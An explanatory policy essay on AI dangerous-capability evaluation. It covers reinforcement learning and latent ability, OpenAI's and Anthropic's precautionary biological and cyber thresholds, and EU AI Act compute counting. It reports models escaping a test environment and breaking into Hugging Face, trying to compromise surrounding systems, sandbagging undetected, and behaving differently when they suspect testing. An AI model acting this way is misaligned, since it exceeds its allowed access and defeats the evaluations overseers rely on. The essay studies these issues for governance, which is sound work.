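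In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained models in three rounds. In each round, they chose ten problems that the model had first solved after a little more than 32 attempts and ten that were just too hard for it to solve in 256. They trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to these 20 problems, then applied reinforcement learning. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Some of the new ability presumably came from the stronger model, as it does in distillation.

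### Tasks with many steps

The best evidence that reinforcement learning adds ability comes from models that use tools. Zhai and Shao (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, varied how many attempts a model had and how many times it could interact with its environment in each attempt. The trained model's lead over its base model widened as attempts increased, whereas in maths it usually narrows. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that the trained model kept its lead as attempts increased.

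Long tasks seem to be different because the chance of failure compounds with each step. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, as AISI's simulated corporate network does, and any failed step ends the attempt. A base model that succeeds at each step half the time completes the attack about once in four billion attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 90 per cent, the model completes the attack on about 3.4 per cent of attempts, and is almost certain to succeed at least once in 200. Training has only made each step more reliable, but no realistic number of attempts would have produced the complete attack from the base model. On tasks like this, one side of the debate can say that training added an ability and the other that it made existing ability reliable, and both can be describing the same change.

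Whether reinforcement learning adds ability also depends on what the model learned earlier. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found gains at 128 attempts per problem only when pretraining had covered a task lightly and the reinforcement learning problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining covers maths and programming heavily, which may be why studies of those subjects had the most pessimistic results.

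Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning extended two-part chains of calculations to longer ones, but achieved nothing when earlier training had included no chains. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites an experiment in which models learned combinations they had never seen, and concludes that further training may enable a model to do a task it has never completed. If so, inability arguments are weaker, because they treat repeated failure as evidence of safety.

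*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey from February, called the debate unresolved. Later results suggest that the answer depends on the task. Reinforcement learning seems mostly to improve reliability on short maths problems, with some losses, and to add more ability on long tasks with tools. But these experiments mostly use fairly small open models, and the leading companies train much larger ones on far more varied tasks.

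### Latent ability and further training

To the extent that training makes rare successes reliable, a base model can have a dangerous ability that single-attempt tests miss. An evaluator who gave the base model one attempt at each of the graph-colouring puzzles would have scored it at 12 per cent and seen little sign that one round of training could raise that to 96.

Some of this ability is accessible without further training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) describes a way of sampling from a base model that favours answers the model already gives a high probability. If the method raises probabilities to the fourth power, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes 81 times as likely. The method's single-attempt results matched a leading reinforcement-learning method and sometimes beat it. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), the same sampling method gained 2.4 to 3.5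 points on a standard maths test but did not recover the benefit of reinforcement learning on harder AIME problems. Across four comparisons, the trained models were still ahead by roughly 5 to 14 points.

A stronger test is to elicit the ability with further training. Evaluators train a copy of the model on tasks that resemble the dangerous one, then measure its success on similar tasks it hasn't seen. They can train it on worked solutions or, where a program can grade the attempts, with reinforcement learning. A large gain from a little training suggests that the model nearly had the ability already. But a little training can also introduce something new, as Cai and colleagues showed with 20 problems a round.

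If a threat model includes stolen or openly published parameters, the risk depends on whether the attacker could afford the same training, and hardly at all on whether that training reveals an ability or adds one. A threshold for this threat model would have to state a limit on training as well as on tokens and attempts. Evaluators should also test the original model with many attempts, because training can remove some of the solutions they are looking for. Where no program can grade the task, a failed attempt at elicitation is weak evidence that an attacker would also fail, since a more patient attacker might pay experts to write worked solutions.

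### When a verdict expires

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, throughout training. If reinforcement learning adds ability, finding that an early checkpoint is below a threshold is weak evidence about a later one. The finding can also become outdated if training only improves reliability, because the difference between 12 and 96 per cent matters a great deal to a company that wants AI to replace its engineers. Finding that the final model is below the threshold doesn't show that earlier checkpoints are too. In Yue and colleagues' AIME test, the base model solved four problems that the trained one didn't, and either model might be stolen.

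Developers' rules on retesting have mostly used rough triggers. From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic's policy called for a new full assessment once a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or once six months of fine-tuning and other elicitation work had accumulated. Under its first framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers each frontier model the company plans to release, and incremental updates with an unexpectedly large increase in capability. The EU Code of Practice calls for lighter tests at trigger points that a developer may define by time, training compute or stage of development.

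Reinforcement learning can improve a model without setting off several of these triggers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks apart, which is less than either calendar interval. Effective compute should include improvements from training methods, but someone has to work out how much extra compute a round of reinforcement learning is worth. A rule that covers updates with unexpectedly large gains works only if the developer has already run tests that would reveal those gains. Running a fixed set of tasks before reinforcement learning and at intervals during it would provide a more direct trigger. Yang's analysis suggests that evaluators with limited budgets should add tasks before they add attempts at each task, because adding tasks does more to separate real changes from noise.

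A low score from a later checkpoint may also be weaker evidence of inability than the same score from an earlier one, because a model's awareness of being tested can rise during reinforcement learning. In an experimental run that Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in 2025, the rate at which a model's reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. Later findings vary. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks extremely rare in its tests, but warns that a model may be aware without writing it down. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined distinguished tests from ordinary use internally, and notes that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models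 that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it showed suspicion and 39 per cent of the others. These studies mostly concern behaviour rather than ability, but a model that behaves more carefully when it detects a test might also hold back on a dangerous task it could complete.

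## Biological and cyber thresholds treated as reached on precaution

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability if the testers gave it too small a budget or the model held back. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, OpenAI and Anthropic have responded to this problem by treating some thresholds as reached before anyone had shown that a model reached them. Both companies define these thresholds by real-world outcomes, such as a novice making a weapon.

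### The wording of the levels

OpenAI's 2025 framework and Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 contain these definitions, in which CB stands for chemical and biological:

| Threshold | What a model at this level can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High, biological and chemical | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
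| OpenAI, High, cybersecurity | Remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws |
| OpenAI, Critical, cybersecurity | Without human intervention, find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from only a high-level goal |
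| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain and deploy weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons with catastrophic potential |

A hardened target is one whose owners have taken extra steps to secure it. OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and Anthropic's example for CB-1 is someone with an undergraduate science degree. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team can use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists they would otherwise have to recruit.

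Two careful evaluators could disagree about what counts as "meaningful", "significantly", "reasonably hardened" or "many". AI Lab Watch calls the High cyber threshold vague and worries that AI could massively boost human attackers before it automates anything. Suppose a model lets ten attackers do the work of a hundred, but people still choose every target and approve every step. OpenAI's definition introduces its examples of automation with the word "including", so one evaluator could rate this model High while another could insist that High requires automation.

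None of the definitions includes a token budget or a number of attempts. OpenAI's framework partly makes up for this by telling testers to approximate what the attacker in the threat model could get out of the model, using the highest settings, the best available harness and a version that rarely refuses. Testers still set the budget themselves, and no model completed AISI's simulated corporate network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

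### ChatGPT agent and the burden of proof

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate software for its user. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI had warned of rising biological risk that June and that the agent "did indeed rate 'high'". OpenAI's own claim was weaker, because it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm but chose to treat it as High and apply the safeguards anyway.

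Treating the thresholds as reached on precaution reversed the burden of proof. On a plain reading, a capability threshold requires safeguards once the evidence shows that a model has the capability, whereas the precautionary rule requires them unless the evidence shows that it doesn't. The two rules have the same result for very weak and very strong models but differ for those in between.

A simple calculation shows when precaution makes sense. Let q be the evaluator's probability that the model has the ability, C the cost of safeguards that turn out to be unnecessary, and H the expected harm of leaving out safeguards that turn out to be necessary. Applying them is the better choice when

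$$q\,H>(1-q)\,C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If H is 19 times C, the evaluator should apply the safeguards whenever q is above 5 per cent. For a possible mass-casualty weapon, the ratio could be much larger and the cut-off much lower. "Cannot rule out" works like a low cut-off, but OpenAI's definitions don't give a number.

OpenAI's framework already allowed for this approach. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability level. The Safety Advisory Group can then ask for deeper evidence, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies, and the verdict reflects "holistic judgment". The framework also treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model could do in real use. If evaluators apply that principle, a low score alone cannot show that a model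 is below a threshold.

Treating a threshold as reached on precaution lets it take effect without an exact measurement. A company can strengthen its security before anyone agrees on how much assistance is "meaningful". Anthropic reasons similarly about CB-1. It finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold, so it has conservatively treated several models, including Opus 5, as if they pass it. It considers the exact answer less important once the safeguards are in place.

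### High in cybersecurity

OpenAI took the same approach to cyberattacks, this time before it had a model to apply it to. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. In December, according to Axios, the company was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels" of cyber capability. Early the next year, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that upcoming releases of its coding model, Codex, would be the first at High, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, as High, again as a precaution.

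OpenAI's framework lists safeguards against misalignment among the requirements for large-scale internal use of a model at High. Safety experts accused the company of omitting them for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, and that the model had not demonstrated this ability (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*). The framework uses that phrase in its description of the risk but doesn't repeat it in the list of required safeguards.

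OpenAI thus treated the model as having reached the cyber threshold without requiring proof, but assumed it lacked long-range autonomy until it demonstrated that ability. A precautionary rule protects much less if a company can add a second condition and require proof that the model meets it.

### Whether a model had already reached Critical

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several safety experts told Nolan that this appeared to meet the definition of Critical, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought the incident met the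 definition on a plain reading, but that the phrase "all severity levels" was open to dispute because the definition might require a more severe kind of flaw than the models had exploited.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level but promised a technical report after a review. On August 7, OpenAI stated that it had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High, and that Astra had not taken part in the incident. It did not give a separate assessment of the unreleased model that had taken part.

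A break-in at one company doesn't establish that a model can exploit flaws of all severities in many critical systems, which is one of the definition's two conditions. The incident was better evidence for the other, which requires only a novel attack on a hardened target, given a high-level goal. Johnson's point about severity doesn't apply to that condition. Whether the incident met it depends on how well defended the target was, how original the attack was and how much direction the models had. OpenAI could have published its view on each of these. The precautionary standard would also have required it to explain how it could rule out Critical for the unreleased model.

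### Astra, from "cannot rule out" to Critical

OpenAI applied the precautionary standard to Astra on August 7. It found that it could not rule out Critical capability, though Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that this finding did not yet classify the model as Critical. Even so, the company immediately tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new requirements. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* still described the evidence as preliminary.

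On September 1, OpenAI announced that it believed Astra met the threshold. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds the test, and OpenAI was also concerned that Astra might have seen the flaws in training. It therefore built a new version from 20 severe, more recently disclosed flaws in a browser component. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer output tokens, and also found and exploited two unreported flaws. Experts then tested it against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it turned unknown flaws in both into working attacks.

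This is strong evidence, and much closer to the threat than a benchmark score. It still does not meet the literal definition, since one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems and OpenAI's account doesn't go through the severity levels. OpenAI may have had more results than it published, and it was reasonable to generalise from browsers and operating systems, which are among the most carefully defended software. But even at this stage, the finding rested on judgement as well as measurement.

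The precautionary decision seems to have had more practical effect than the formal designation. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra 25 days before it designated the model Critical. It had paused a large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra until the run met new safety and security requirements, and it restarted the run on August 28, four days before the designation. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. On September 3 OpenAI began releasing the model, limiting its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers, and in November it gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same cyber rating.

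Astra's rating describes what it can do, not how it tends to behave. In tests modelled on the July incident and run without cyber safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to compromise the surrounding systems in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra, which is at the higher level, never did. This difference in behaviour matters more for accidents than for misuse, because in misuse the intention to attack comes from the user.

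In its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. But the rewrite was still under way in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and the company appears to have designated Astra under the old version. The precautionary rule gave the company a few weeks' notice of the Critical level, which was time to strengthen its controls but apparently not to finish the rewrite.

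### How much a failed test can exclude

A precautionary rule makes the verdict depend heavily on the quality of the tests. Suppose an evaluator starts with a probability q that a model has the ability, and that a test would reveal the ability with probability s if it were there. If a model without the ability always fails, then after a failure the probability falls to

$$q'=\frac{q(1-s)}{q(1-s)+(1-q)}.$$

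If q is 30 per cent and the model fails a test that would catch the ability nine times in ten, the probability that it has the ability falls to about 4 per cent, below the 5 per cent cut-off in the earlier example. If the test would catch the ability only half the time, the probability falls only to about 18 per cent. The safeguards should therefore be lifted after a failing score on the first test but not after the same score on the second.

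An honest evaluator with a poor test will keep safeguards on a harmless model, which is wasteful but safe. The danger is that an evaluator mistakes a poor test for a good one. Nobody knows s exactly, and a company that wants to release a model has a reason to estimate it generously, so it matters who runs the tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

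Recent reasoning models may also make s smaller. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in tests where the company pushed the model to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without detection. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted version, Fable 5.2, suspected more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Neither finding shows that a model concealed a dangerous skill on a real test. For models that might sandbag, OpenAI's framework calls for either elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging or a conservative upper bound on their ability. However, a very cautious bound would put nearly every strong model over the threshold.

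In that case the threshold works as a default set of safeguards for every new frontier model and no longer sorts models by danger. Both companies now use their lower biological levels in roughly this way. This can be sensible, but it restricts legitimate users. Fable's filters block most biology research tasks. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 40 per cent fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. It considers the new safeguards just as robust, and if it is right, many of the earlier blocks prevented no harm.

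### Where Anthropic still claims to exclude the ability

Anthropic has not extended its precautionary treatment to CB-2. It determined that Opus 5 does not cross that threshold, although the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests and slightly better on some. Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in this field. The judgment about Opus 5 therefore depends partly on the earlier judgment that Mythos 5 was below the threshold, and an error in the earlier judgment would carry over to Opus 5.

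In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (thezvi, 2026), Mowshowitz quotes the results of an exercise with teams of experts, part of Anthropic's November assessment of Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other thought they could not have completed the task in the allotted 16 hours without the model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was or which technical details mattered.

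Low feasibility is a good reason to doubt that the model can replace a world-leading specialist. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but wants to know what number would have changed it. Without such a number, each model can look like a modest step beyond the last, and he doubts that the method would catch a sudden change in advance. An "indicative threshold" like those OpenAI uses for automated tests would help, such as a feasibility score at which Anthropic would start treating CB-2 as reached.

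Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an updated definition of the novel weapons threshold among the changes since the previous report, so verdicts from before and after the change may not be directly comparable.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Uplift trials can test biological thresholds more directly. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues (2026) ran one in a physical laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of tasks that together represent the practical work of producing a virus.

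Four of the 77 novices with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent), so there was no sign that the models helped. But the trial could easily have missed a real effect. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse with the models to about 6 points better, and 6 points would nearly double the completion rate. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

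The individual tasks gave more data. In an analysis devised after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes a lower chance of success, no effect and a substantial benefit. If success on each of three successive tasks became 1.4 times as likely, independently of the others, completing all three would become about 2.7 times as likely. The trial had only nine completions in total, so it cannot quite rule out an increase that large.

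So the trial doesn't show that OpenAI was wrong to treat ChatGPT agent as High. It makes it less likely that the models of the time gave a very large uplift, but under a precautionary rule OpenAI would have needed a narrower interval to drop the safeguards. The trial's baseline also differs from OpenAI's, since the comparison group had the internet of 2025 and OpenAI's definition refers to the tools of 2021.

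A trial like this works regardless of how the developer trained the model. More reinforcement learning, a larger token budget or a better harness affects the result only by changing what participants manage to do. The participants' skill with AI also matters, and those with more practice might get more out of the same model.

The disadvantage of such a trial is that it is slow. This one ran from June to August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, the month OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. Companies can't repeat such work for every release, and Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that don't push the frontier of capability. Evaluators could still use the trial to calibrate automated biology tests, by checking how the mid-2025 models scored on them when their effect in the laboratory was too small to detect with 153 participants. A later model that scores far higher would be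 outside the range that anyone has checked against a laboratory trial.

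## The training-compute threshold in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies on a figure that a developer can estimate before training starts, which avoids the delay of a laboratory trial. It presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, if the developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train it. The token budget, harness and elicitation effort used to test a model don't change that figure. But reinforcement learning complicates the count, and it lets models with the same count differ much more in ability.

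### From a number of operations to a legal duty

Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding but set out how the Commission will enforce the Act. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, which may be before training begins. It must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

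The developer can contest the presumption, for example with benchmark results showing that its model is not among the most advanced. The developer must prove its case, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Good safeguards don't help its case, because the Commission regards them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. In principle, such a model meets the legal definition even without a designation. But the guidelines leave the tests for equivalence to later legislation. Until then, developers have to notify the Commission only on the basis of a model's operation count, so in practice someone at the Commission or on the panel has to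 notice a model below the threshold.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the threshold as 10^25 in April 2026, although the Act allows the Commission to change the number and add benchmarks. The main change in 2026 was that, from August 2, the Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

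The case for using compute is largely practical. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute correlates with capability and risk, is easy to calculate, and is hard to reduce without making the model worse. Outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. A compute threshold also spares small companies, which can't afford training runs large enough to reach it.

### What developers count

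As a general rule, developers must count all the computing power that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning by name, but they include any computing power that directly contributes to changing the parameters, so it counts. The main rules are as follows:

| Counts toward the threshold | Need not count |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and anything else that updates the parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming |
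| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly available |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training a parent model in distillation |
| | Training a reward model to grade attempts |
| | Research experiments that only taught the staff something |

This is broader than the usual practice. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, no agreed standard exists for measuring training compute, and most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. A published estimate may therefore be lower than the figure the Act requires.

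For many large language models, the guidelines approximate the number of operations as

$$C\approx 6\times\text{parameters}\times\text{training tokens}.$$

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10^24 operations. Suppose the model then generates 10 trillion tokens of attempted solutions during reinforcement learning. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so this adds 2 × 10^24. The developer discards 7 trillion of these tokens, from problems where the attempts all failed or all succeeded, because the model can't learn from them. Training on the other 3 trillion adds 1.8 × 10^24 and brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, just over the Act's threshold of 10^25.

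If the developer left out the compute used to generate the discarded attempts, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold. The guidelines' rule on synthetic data suggests that this compute counts. In its example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. But failed experiments in generating synthetic data don't count, and the guidelines don't explain how to tell a failed experiment from a wasteful part of a successful run. They also don't mention the compute used to run an AI grader, as opposed to training one. A grader of the same size as the model that read every attempt would add another 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

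The guidelines also allow estimates to be off by up to 30 per cent, which is more than the difference between these two totals. Heim and Koessler didn't think such details were critical, because the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Their argument is reasonable for the leading companies, whose models soon pass the threshold by a wide margin, but weaker for a developer trying to stay just below it.

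### More computing power at deployment

An exact count would still leave out the computing power used to run the model. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued that this "threatens to break" the whole approach. He considered two possibilities: developers might put most of their additional computing power into running models, or into having models do more reasoning during training.

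If the computing power goes into deployment, a model below the line can perform like one above it. Ord suggests a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in computing power at deployment is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual computing power would then perform like one trained with

$$10^{\,24+0.7\times 4}=10^{26.8}$$

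operations, or about 6 × 10^26. Few people could afford this for everyday use, but someone might pay for it on a small number of important tasks.

Ord points out that adding deployment compute to the count would make the total depend on who was running the model and for what purpose, whereas compute thresholds aim to regulate "dangerous objects, not dangerous uses of objects". He suggests a lower training threshold, such as 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning, although this would make the rules more complicated.

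His later version of the argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), is more cautious. It says the change complicates thresholds but doesn't necessarily mean they should be abandoned, since the most capable models will probably still be trained with a lot of computing power. It also notes that the EU's Code of Practice already requires developers to account for computing power at deployment. But that requirement applies only to developers whose models the Act has already classified as posing systemic risk.

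### A tenfold gain below the line

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimates how much of a difference reasoning makes. It uses a measure called compute-equivalent gain:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{pretraining compute the base model would need to match the reasoning model}}{\text{training compute the base model actually had}}.$$

Epoch AI fitted a curve relating the training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores, then used it to estimate how much training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about nine times GPT-4o's actual training compute. Estimates for other early reasoning models and two maths benchmarks ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

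Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models it studied probably took less than 20 per cent more training compute than their base models, so reinforcement learning might bring the total to 6 × 10^24, still well below the threshold of 10^25. With a tenfold gain, however, the model performs like a conventional one trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the threshold.

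The gain depends on the task and on how long the model thinks. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning. On one of these, which asks where a photograph was taken, the example model might still perform like one trained with 5 × 10^24 operations. On a maths test where the gain was a hundredfold, it would perform like one trained with 5 × 10^26. In Anthropic's models, the gain came about equally from reasoning training and from longer thinking, so a tenfold gain would be roughly threefold from each. Without the longer thinking, the example model would perform like one trained with about 1.6 × 10^25.

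These estimates are highly uncertain, partly because Epoch AI had to guess which base model each reasoning model came from. But at least one model fits the pattern. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 3.5 × 10^24 operations and notes that it matched the performance OpenAI had reported for o1. Even if that figure omits some of the data generation that the Act counts, the omitted compute would have to be nearly twice the figure itself for R1 to exceed the threshold.

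The number of operations is still well defined in all these examples. Two teams with the developer's records could agree on 6 × 10^24, but that number no longer corresponds to the same level of ability as it did before reasoning models.

The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities somewhat reduces the problem. Because it compares a model with the most advanced ones, a gain that every developer shared equally would leave the ranking unchanged. But the gains aren't equal, and newer models don't always use more training compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, also doesn't become less serious when other models become more capable too.

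### How far extra thinking can replace training

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) replies to Ord with data from public benchmarks. He wrote it as a fellow of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. He found that models trained with more computing power scored higher at any given token budget. In every half-year he studied, scores also levelled off after a certain number of tokens. He concludes that training thresholds remain useful, though he thinks they should allow for the gains from reasoning.

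The limit on useful thinking supports that conclusion better than his figure for the trade-off does. To score 70 per cent on the science test, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla says that using a tenth of the training compute requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more tokens. This nearly matches Ord's rule, because 1/1.4 is about 0.7. But the two token counts differ by a factor of about 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, which would mean that replacing training with thinking takes fewer extra tokens than Ord assumed.

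The disagreement is mostly about where the gains from using more tokens stop. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the useful token budget generally grows over time, and AISI's cybersecurity scores were still rising at 50 million tokens per attempt. His analysis leaves out repeated attempts with a check on the results, which are especially useful to attackers. He says they deserve further study. His evidence makes it less likely that a model trained with 10^24 operations could generally perform like one trained with 10^27, but it doesn't rule this out on a few dangerous tasks.

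### When models help to train other models

Ord finds the effects less clear if developers use the additional computing power during training. A model that reasons for a long time can write high-quality data for pretraining a larger one. The operation count then rises with ability, much as it did before reasoning models, so the threshold becomes more informative again.

More worryingly, a developer could repeatedly have a model think at length to get better answers, then train a new model to give equally good answers without the extra thinking. DeepMind trained its Go program AlphaGo Zero in this way. After 40 days, its rating was 5,185 when it could search through possible moves and 3,055, about the level of a professional, when it could not. Much of the benefit of searching had passed into its parameters. Nobody has shown that this works equally well for language models, and Ord warns that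 the gains may soon stop. Ruiloba Portilla sees only circumstantial evidence that companies are doing it, but notes that the cost of generating the training data is falling fast.

Ord expects such a model to exceed the Act's threshold, because thinking done during training counts as training compute. Under the Commission's guidelines, whether it does depends on how the developer organises the training. Suppose each of ten rounds takes 2 × 10^24 operations to generate private data and 3 × 10^24 to train a model on it. If the developer continues training the same network, all ten rounds count, for a total of 5 × 10^25. If it starts a fresh network each round, the earlier models are parents in distillation and their training doesn't count. The final model's total is then 5 × 10^24, half the threshold, although the developer used the same amount of compute. Publishing the last round's data would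 cut the total to 3 × 10^24.

Leaving out parent models is practical because a developer often can't find out how much computing power another company used. But the count then depends on where one model ends and the next begins, which can be complicated, as DeepSeek's models show. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly on the outputs of an early version of R1, which was based on the older V2.5. R1's total should therefore include V3's training and any private data that the early R1 generated for V3, but not the training of the early R1.

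Ord is also concerned that outsiders might not learn about a powerful model that a company keeps for itself, because the Act applies only when a company puts a model on the EU market. The guidelines partly address this by including models used internally for processes essential to a product or service. It is debatable whether that covers a model used only to train other models.

### Reinforcement learning by another company

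The rules also depend on who does the training. If the original developer adds reinforcement learning, even after release, the guidelines treat the result as the same model and add the new training compute to the original total. Another company that does this becomes responsible for the modified model only if the training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative criterion for such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

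The early reasoning models would have fallen below that criterion, because their extra training probably used less than a fifth of the original compute. An outside company could therefore improve an existing model tenfold on some tasks without becoming responsible for it, unless the Commission considered the actual change in ability instead of the criterion.

A modification can also take the total over 10^25 without reaching one third of the original compute. If a company applies 2.5 × 10^24 operations of reinforcement learning to an open model trained with 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25. The modification is only 31 per cent of the original, so the company has no duties under the indicative criterion, and the original developer stayed below the threshold. The Commission could still designate the modified model.

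### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler treat training compute as an initial filter, not a measure of capability. The filter should alert regulators to a model and make the developer study its risks, and capability tests should then determine which safeguards the model needs. The Act broadly works this way, and a developer whose model is harmless can contest the classification. This approach deals well with harmless models above the threshold, but a dangerous model below it may never be tested, and this is more likely to happen with reasoning models.

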